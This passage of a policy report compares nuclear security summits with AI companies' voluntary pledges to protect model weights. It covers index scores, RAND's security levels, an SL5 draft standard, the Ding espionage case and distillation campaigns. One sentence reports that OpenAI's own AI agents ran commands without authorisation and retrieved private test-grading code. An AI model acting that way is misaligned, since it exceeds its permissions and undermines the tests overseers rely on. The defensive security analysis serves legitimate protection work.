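NTI published further editions of its index in 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2026, again scoring mainly countries' rules and commitments. Neakrase writes that many countries kept improving their security after the summits ended, although progress had slowed markedly by 2020. The median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, in the 2023 edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World*. NTI found that eight countries had increased their stocks in the previous three years: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and Britain. All but Iran and North Korea had taken part in the summits.

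The trend was better among Global South countries with no bomb material. Their median score rose by 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023, according to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*. These countries matter less for preventing theft because they have no material to steal, but smugglers might cross their territory.

In September 2026, NTI (2026) reported that scores had fallen sharply for Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia lost points mainly for suspending cooperation and producing more material. The American score fell further than any country's had between two editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial nuclear plants, had lost some of its independence from the government.

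The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) gives an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required the NRC to stage a mock attack at every operating power reactor every three years. In April 2026 the NRC revealed that it would phase out the inspections it ran itself. These inspections concern sabotage of power stations, while the Department of Energy is responsible for the HEU at Y-12. The record fall therefore reflects American regulation more than how easily a thief could get material for a bomb.

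NTI also identified 12 countries that were still improving their own security and helping others. But many countries still lack basic precautions. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year.

### Finished work or missing deadlines

Russia's claim that the agenda was exhausted was convenient, but a version of it is defensible. By 2016 governments had removed most of the material that its owners were willing to give up. Only two more countries have given up their stocks since then, by Neakrase's count. Malin and Roth had expected political obstacles to removing hundreds of kilograms of HEU from Belarus and South Africa, and no summit had overcome them. Holgate also considers the decline partly natural, since many of the risks had been permanently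 eliminated and politicians had newer ones to deal with.

The timing supports this explanation for removals and conversions, which had both slowed while leaders were still meeting. It fits recurring tasks much less well. Nearly all the participants had published progress reports for the summits, but in the 2023 index only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported any progress in the previous two years. The two groups of countries overlap considerably, though they aren't identical, and reporting doesn't depend on new reactor fuel. The number of peer review missions also fell, although a government can always invite another. For these tasks, the more likely cause is that leaders no longer had a date on which they had to answer to each other.

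If governments had merely run out of easy improvements, the scores should have levelled off, not fallen. The loss of the summits' deadlines may have pushed them down, but so may the pandemic, which halted peer reviews and most travel, and the war in Ukraine, which split the IAEA's members. Roth's account of the contact group suggests that attention was already fading before either event. Continued summits would probably not have saved the cooperation with Russia, which ended while the summits were still going on.

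Most of the people who supplied this evidence, like the earlier evaluators, wanted the summits to succeed. Their judgement that attention has faded could reflect disappointment, but the numbers of reports and missions don't depend on that judgement.

The summits' effects lasted longest where a government had to act only once. Highly enriched uranium left Ukraine in 2012, so it was not in the country when Russia invaded ten years later. The number of countries requiring plant guards to train with outside forces also rose into the early 2020s, although no country has added the requirement since 2023. Arrangements that depended on officials' continued interest faded sooner. The 2014 joint statement, for example, stopped gaining subscribers within four years of the final summit. But members of the amended convention still agreed on a detailed closing document in 2022, shortly after Russia invaded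 Ukraine.

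## AI companies' pledges to protect model weights

In July 2023, seven American AI companies first promised the White House that they would guard their model weights. Sixteen companies from around the world made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul ten months later, and agreed to publish, by the next summit, their plans for keeping it. Weights need guarding for as long as they are valuable, so these pledges are more like governments' promises to keep hosting peer reviews, which they neglected after 2016, than like Ukraine's promise to ship out its uranium, which it could finish.

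### What the companies promised

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted eight voluntary commitments, on subjects ranging from safety tests to watermarks for AI-generated images. Under the third, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Each company would:

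- give access to the weights only to people whose jobs require it;
- run a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, matching the protection of its most valuable trade secrets;
- store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* links this emphasis on weights to warnings from senior American officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, that China might try to steal leading models. The US government had already briefed the leading companies on cybersecurity.

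The commitment doesn't specify how strong an attacker the defences should stop. The word "appropriately" leaves each company to decide how much protection is enough, much as the amended convention leaves that decision to each state. Protecting weights like other trade secrets repeats the "prudent businessmen" standard of 1955.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so GPT-4's weights were not covered. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system". These eight companies' commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.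 The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until such rules took effect.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), nine of the 16 signatories had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

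The Seoul text repeats the White House wording on weights almost exactly, in a list of current best practices. It goes further by requiring each company to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how it would stay below them, for example through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". A company that could not stay below the thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies had to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The White House commitments included no such deadline and no consequence for poor security.

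This resembled the joint pledges at the nuclear summits, except that companies made it instead of countries. It had a similar gap in membership, since two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed by the end of 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a separate set of Chinese industry commitments used language much like Seoul's, so some Chinese companies may have accepted similar duties without signing a foreign pledge.

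### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies that signed the commitments had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording wherever they could. They searched blog posts, technical reports, policies and other material that each company had published by the end of 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

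The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Of the eight commitments, they scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The table lists the three indicators for this commitment and omits Palantir for reasons explained below.

| Indicator | What counted as evidence | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | Controls that protect the weights in particular, beyond general cloud security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
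| Insider threat detection programme | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Access to weights limited to relevant staff | Limits on access to the weights, beyond limits on data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The study is slightly inconsistent about Palantir. The headline figures count the company as scoring zero, but the detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of zeros to ten. The most sensible choice is to leave Palantir out, which hardly changes the finding and gives an average of 18%, with ten of the 15 remaining companies scoring zero.

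No company that joined after the first group of seven earned any of the eight points in the table. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme against insider threats, although insiders were behind nearly all the known thefts of bomb material. It earned this point for a policy document, which indicates that the programme exists but not how well it works.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on insider threats, although the study's own references include a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". IBM and Salesforce sell services against insider threats and probably use them to protect their own models, but neither clearly said so.

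Another reason some of the zeros matter little is that Meta, IBM and Nvidia had published the weights of the models the study used to score them. The commitment covers only unreleased weights, so it applied to those models only until publication. Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to ask for the same protection from companies that mostly don't develop models. The average counts OpenAI and Salesforce equally, though a foreign intelligence service would presumably want OpenAI's weights more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which perhaps had the most valuable weights at the time, scored 67%, 67% and 33%.

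The scoring also required judgement. Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access because its policy described access controls without mentioning weights. Google got that point, apparently for a general description of how it protects its services. With so few points in total, one such decision changes the average by about two percentage points.

Many companies disclosed very little about their security. Secrecy is a poor reason for not confirming that a defence exists, even if it justifies withholding the details. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security would help attackers, but they point out that each indicator was met by at least one company. A thief gains very little from learning that a company has an insider threat programme, and might even be deterred. Governments disclosed roughly this much in their nuclear progress reports without exposing their defences.

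Governments, however, had agreed to publish progress reports, while the White House had asked companies for public reports mainly on what their models could do and how safe they were. A company could protect its weights well, publish nothing about it and still keep its promise. So the zeros are better evidence that the commitment lacked a reporting rule than that companies broke it.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published information about how they were following the commitments. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that lists each of its promises next to what it has done, but they disagree with some of the other accounts. One statement they quote, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", only repeats the promise. Like the nuclear progress reports, these accounts followed no common format. Wang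 and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success and require a public report, for example after six months.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit. They used 65 criteria adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

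The scores for security measures varied more than those for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon got 74% because it provided nearly three pages of details, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft got 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and Naver and xAI 0%. In its framework, xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

Amazon's result further weakens the argument from secrecy, since the company evidently thought it could publish those three pages safely. Amazon also sells cloud computing, so it has more commercial reason than most AI developers to advertise its security. In the earlier study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, Amazon met only one of the three indicators for weights. The two scores measure different things, but they show how much a company's rating can depend on what it decides to write down.

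Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders verify their security, and each scored 25% for it. Anthropic had not made its planned audits mandatory, while OpenAI required them for models at one level of danger but gave no detail for the most dangerous level. G42 got the highest score, 90%, for explaining how secure its models would need to be, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so that score warrants some caution.

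Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a company can write a good framework without following it. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. A company with sparse documents may also have excellent security. NTI's nuclear index had the same weakness.

The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators but did not score how well they protect their weights. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this protection because "this information is rarely disclosed publicly". It did ask companies about their safety practices in general, and five of the nine answered its detailed survey. Three years after the first pledge, outsiders still could not tell whether companies were keeping it.

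They could see companies changing other promises. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has reason to stress such retreats, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

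This matters for weights because the Seoul text made good security a condition for going ahead. If a company no longer intends to stop when it can't meet its own standards, it has less reason to meet them. In 2025, some frameworks already allowed companies to go ahead with weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own model if a competitor built a dangerous one without equivalent safeguards. Strict security costs money and slows researchers down, which can put a company behind less careful competitors. A government has no comparable reason to guard its plutonium less carefully when its neighbour does.

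### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. Experience with the nuclear summits suggests that such meetings are most useful when participants are held accountable for earlier promises. At the first AI summit, held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that focused heavily on AI safety. Four leading developers also agreed to allow testing of their models before release.

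The Bletchley summit produced some of the best public evidence on weight security. Both of Microsoft's points in the study of the White House commitments rest on an update the company prepared for that summit. In a similar document, Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. So a summit date could prompt companies to publish something about their security, much as it had with governments.

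The next meeting, in Seoul, did less to follow up. In April 2024, a month before it, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute the access agreed at Bletchley. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem. The ministry responded by pointing to the new commitments: "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves."

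The White House commitments got no formal review either. On their first anniversary, a journalist, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. The commitments remained in place after Joe Biden left office, but without the administration that had promised to keep reminding the companies of them.

The Seoul summit did set a date for companies to report back, at the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the closest any AI summit came to the nuclear summits' method. The results were mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks by December 2025, out of 20 companies that had signed by then. Some of the companies had begun publishing such policies before Seoul. METR is a non-profit research organisation, so outsiders tracked these pledges, as they had the nuclear ones.

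METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance instead of publishing a framework. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. Mistral's model weights had reportedly leaked only months before it signed in Seoul.

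Twelve out of 20 is well below the 90% of governments that published nuclear progress reports. The comparison is a little unfair, since a government could write whatever it liked in a progress report, while a framework had to set thresholds and explain how the company would stay below them. But the companies had accepted a fixed deadline, and missing it seems to have had few consequences. Leaders at the nuclear summits had sessions where they had to answer to one another, but chief executives had no such session in Paris, and by then the hosts and the largest delegation wanted to discuss other things.

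US Vice President J.D. Vance used the meeting to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", in the words of a White House official quoted by MeriTalk. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, but it signed the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The New Delhi declaration is not binding and favours "industry-led voluntary measures". One of its seven headings is "secure and trusted AI", but none is about theft, and the text describes open-source AI favourably.

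The agenda of the nuclear summits also widened, but their main focus remained securing bomb material. No AI summit has focused mainly on the theft of model weights, which was one item in a long list at Seoul. By New Delhi, the participants included governments that other participants suspect of trying to steal models, so they could hardly have reviewed one another's security there.

Some reporting continues through the G7, the group of large rich democracies. Its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covers the security of model weights, and companies can voluntarily report how they follow it. In September 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a comparison of those reports. This comes closer to the common format that the nuclear sherpas rejected in Buenos Aires than anything the AI summits have produced.

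Companies may also have told governments more than the public knows. Under the Seoul text, they should give "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, details too sensitive to publish. Such private reports could be a good test of security if officials have the expertise to question them. But the text requires companies to share them only "as appropriate", and it gives other governments no right to learn the result. In a nuclear peer review, by contrast, foreign specialists could see the defences for themselves.

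## Security levels for model weights, and how far the companies have got

In Seoul, companies promised "robust" security for their unreleased weights without saying which attackers it should stop. They could specify this using RAND's 2024 study, which defines five classes of attacker and five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that list the defences needed against each class. RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so, like the IAEA's recommendations, they are not binding by themselves. But they are the closest thing AI developers have to a common standard.

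### Five classes of attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Each security level adds defences against attacks that its class of attacker can carry out but weaker classes cannot.

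| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security tools, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few copies, few people with access, hardened interfaces, an insider threat programme |
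| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very strict limits on suppliers |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company needs at least SL3 to protect its weights from its own staff. At SL3 it keeps its weights in a few closely monitored places and reduces the number of people who can reach them. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through a copy-resistant interface, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person.

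At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most critical defences, because state hackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Confidential computing adds a defence in the hardware. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to calculate with it. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use.

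The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. A company's level depends on its weakest defence, because even if it guards its main store perfectly, a thief can take a second copy from a weaker server. In NTI's nuclear index, by contrast, good laws could offset poor guarding in a country's score.

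The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

### Why the top level was out of reach

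RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". The main difficulty is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not think anyone could use existing products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company can cut a research model off from the outside world, but a model that serves customers needs some connection to them.

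RAND recommended developing a new device that would hold the weights and allow only the operations needed to run the model. It would be based on the tamper-resistant hardware that already protects encryption keys. Other SL5 measures also needed development, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to put all of them in place.

Even a company that adopted every measure could not be sure its weights were safe. RAND defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is weaker than its wording for the other levels. Several national security experts said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that has found no intruder may have good security or may have missed one, much as a nuclear plant that reported no theft might not have counted its material.

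### Moving a terabyte

Some of the most practical protection comes from the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it in a little over 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit a second.

A company can build such a limit into the hardware that carries all data out of the place where it keeps the weights. The limit then works even if an intruder has taken over the computers inside unnoticed. It gives the defenders three months to detect the thief, though theft is still possible. Anthropic made limits on outgoing data a central part of its effort to protect its weights.

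The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and it fails if the company overlooks another connection. A thief might also compress the weights to half a byte each, which would cut the time needed to send them out to about 46 days but probably make the model worse. Algorithmic secrets are too small for the limit to protect, since a one-megabyte document would leave in eight seconds. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on outputs that the company sells.

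Bandwidth limits are weakest for popular products. A limit of one megabit a second allows about 20,000 words of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research group. But sending a million customers ten words a second each takes about 480 megabits a second. A thief using all of that capacity could take a terabyte of weights in under five hours. Customers would notice because their answers would stop, but a thief using only 1% of the capacity would still finish in 19 days. RAND reports a "heated debate" about such limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right, depending on whether the model serves a laboratory or the public.

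### Where the companies stand

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, which works with leading AI developers, estimated in *Security* that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought some were well below that and a few might have started on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish their level. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. If both estimates are right, the industry has improved somewhat but still can't reliably stop a state from stealing model weights.

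Two incidents in 2026 raise doubts about whether the companies have reached even SL3. In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 requires a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents, without authorisation, ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private code used to grade tests. This suggests that OpenAI's internal barriers would not have stopped a capable human insider either.

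The companies' published targets are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI's framework of the same year used its own categories. Anthropic has published the most detail about its plans, including the promises it has changed.

Anthropic applies its own standard, called ASL-3, to its most capable models. The company describes this as a high degree of protection against weight theft by most attackers, but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever its competitors do.

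Anthropic no longer makes an unconditional promise to go further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the policy before and after a major revision in February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic itself would need stronger security, equivalent to SL4, for more dangerous models, though a footnote let it do less if competitors did. In the new version, SL4 is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer. Williams and Freund mostly accept this reasoning and note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

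Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers or speed it up dramatically. In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its own models will reach this point as soon as early 2027. By 1 July 2027, it aims to have made "a strong majority" of the improvements it has planned for a general strengthening of its internal systems. So Anthropic may build such a model before it finishes this work, and the finished work may not meet SL4. The policy does include a narrower promise to delay development, if necessary, when Anthropic clearly leads its competitors.

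The recommendation also makes an exception for developers and states bound by a credible safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The exception matters for any agreement between countries, but it assumes that members would stop spying on one another after joining, which would be hard to check.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes another security project, begun in April 2026, to work out how the company could do research under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. Anthropic moved the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into general hardening. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run models in isolated environments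 "in the near future". It had done little work on the physical security included in the original plan.

This is a more useful progress report than most governments gave at the nuclear summits, because it keeps the original wording and explains the delay. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Its risk reports require independent review only in rare circumstances.

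Companies may also have to keep improving their security just to stay at the same level, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, and those attackers now have better tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting security flaws. A criminal group with a model like that might carry out attacks that RAND's experts expected only from states. The measures RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to keep out.

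### A first draft of SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something companies can build. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation whose head helps to lead the project, lists AI company executives, data centre operators and chip suppliers among the participants. The project aims for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not require them to commit to switching.

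*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with knowledge well ahead of published research and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

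The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet, where staff and AI systems do most of their research. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which contain the computers that need direct access to the weights. Only approved and digitally signed programs can run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. If staff need to move more data than the limit allows, they must carry it out on encrypted disks.

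These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also acknowledge that the limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A company could reduce the outgoing data by processing outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer.

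Chips are another obstacle. Commercial AI chips already offer some confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies on the separate main processor for part of its protection. Manufacturers also don't design for an attacker who can physically open the hardware. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies need to request them well in advance.

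Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their employers do not necessarily endorse it. The draft would be more useful as a common standard than RAND's outline, because it specifies what a company should build. But it is incomplete and contains nothing to make companies adopt it.

### What security costs

The most obvious drawback of higher security is slower research. According to RAND, a company at SL4 has to give up far more convenience and efficiency than at lower levels. At SL5, it might have to leave an important service broken because fixing it would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network. Anthropic has already had to make smaller trade-offs of this kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks while it built a system to monitor its models.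 Most of that training had resumed, but some was still waiting for manual checks or better monitoring.

Restrictions on staff could be even more burdensome. Thiergart argued in 2025 that American AI companies could not simply copy the government's methods for guarding secrets, because many of their technical staff are not US citizens and official security clearances take too long. Dividing information so that each person knows only one part of the work would slow research too much, and most engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres.

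The Task Force's draft therefore proposes a private system with five grades of vetting. The people with the most access would face interviews, close monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave, and nobody could be alone with the most sensitive equipment. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest private substitute for government clearance that seems feasible, but they don't know whether it would be enough against a state. A foreign intelligence service can put pressure on an employee's family, as the Northern Bank robbers did, and a company has limited means to detect or prevent that.

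Some measures cost more than a company can justify to its shareholders. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field needed most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, and joint public and private investment in security came sixth. Hardware to protect weights also made the top ten, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for the weights eighth. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from this agenda. They disclose the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

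Stronger outside pressure would increase both security and the burden on companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security, drawing on seven American compliance systems in fields such as nuclear power and health care. It rates government-enforced standards highest for both security and burden on industry, and self-regulation lowest for both.

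### Can a company keep a state out?

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, thinks SL5 is a realistic goal if the United States treats it as a national project. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a concentrated effort to reach it. Thiergart also thinks companies can still reach SL5, although she called the task "really, really hard" and said the work should have started about three years earlier. Both want government help, and neither claims that a company could reach SL5 alone.

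Others are more doubtful. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, thinks SL5 is not currently possible. Anthropic also had doubts about isolated networks in May 2026, but five months later it had built prototypes and was planning to use them. That is modest evidence that at least part of the design is practical, although a prototype without strong physical security is little help in judging whether the design would stop a state.

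These views conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky was describing what companies could do now, while the Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029. The Task Force also designed its draft mainly for a company that uses its best models for its own research, and those models can stay on an isolated network. In 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could run models for customers at all under SL5. The case for security that can withstand state attackers is therefore much stronger for a secret research model than for a product with millions of users.

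Security that falls short of SL5 still helps a company. Thiergart argued that better defences would at least make theft much more expensive, and even the most capable states can mount only a few top-priority operations at a time. The Task Force wants SL5 to be available for companies that are close to automating AI research, but its target date is one to two years after Anthropic thinks its own models might do so.

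## Algorithmic secrets: losses through staff and through the product

A company that kept its weights safe could still lose much of what makes a model valuable. Its employees know how it builds and runs its models, and its customers can train another model on the answers they get. Rivals also learn a good deal lawfully, by hiring people and reading published research.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. The documents described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its large models: its custom chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

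While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then set up his own Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. That was about 19 months after the first upload, so Google had either not noticed the copying or not acted on it.

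Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, since two thousand pages of plain text come to only about 6 megabytes.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

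Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

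The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This assessment helped Ding, but it should worry AI companies, because if a disorganised thief could go on working at Google for 19 months, a trained agent with the same access might never be caught.

### Collecting a model's answers

A developer distills a model by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to produce similar answers. This requires no access to the internal network of the company that owns the first model. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

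On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The table gives the main allegations.

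| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning and specialist knowledge in R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, including Fable 5, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Coding and mathematics in its Kimi models |
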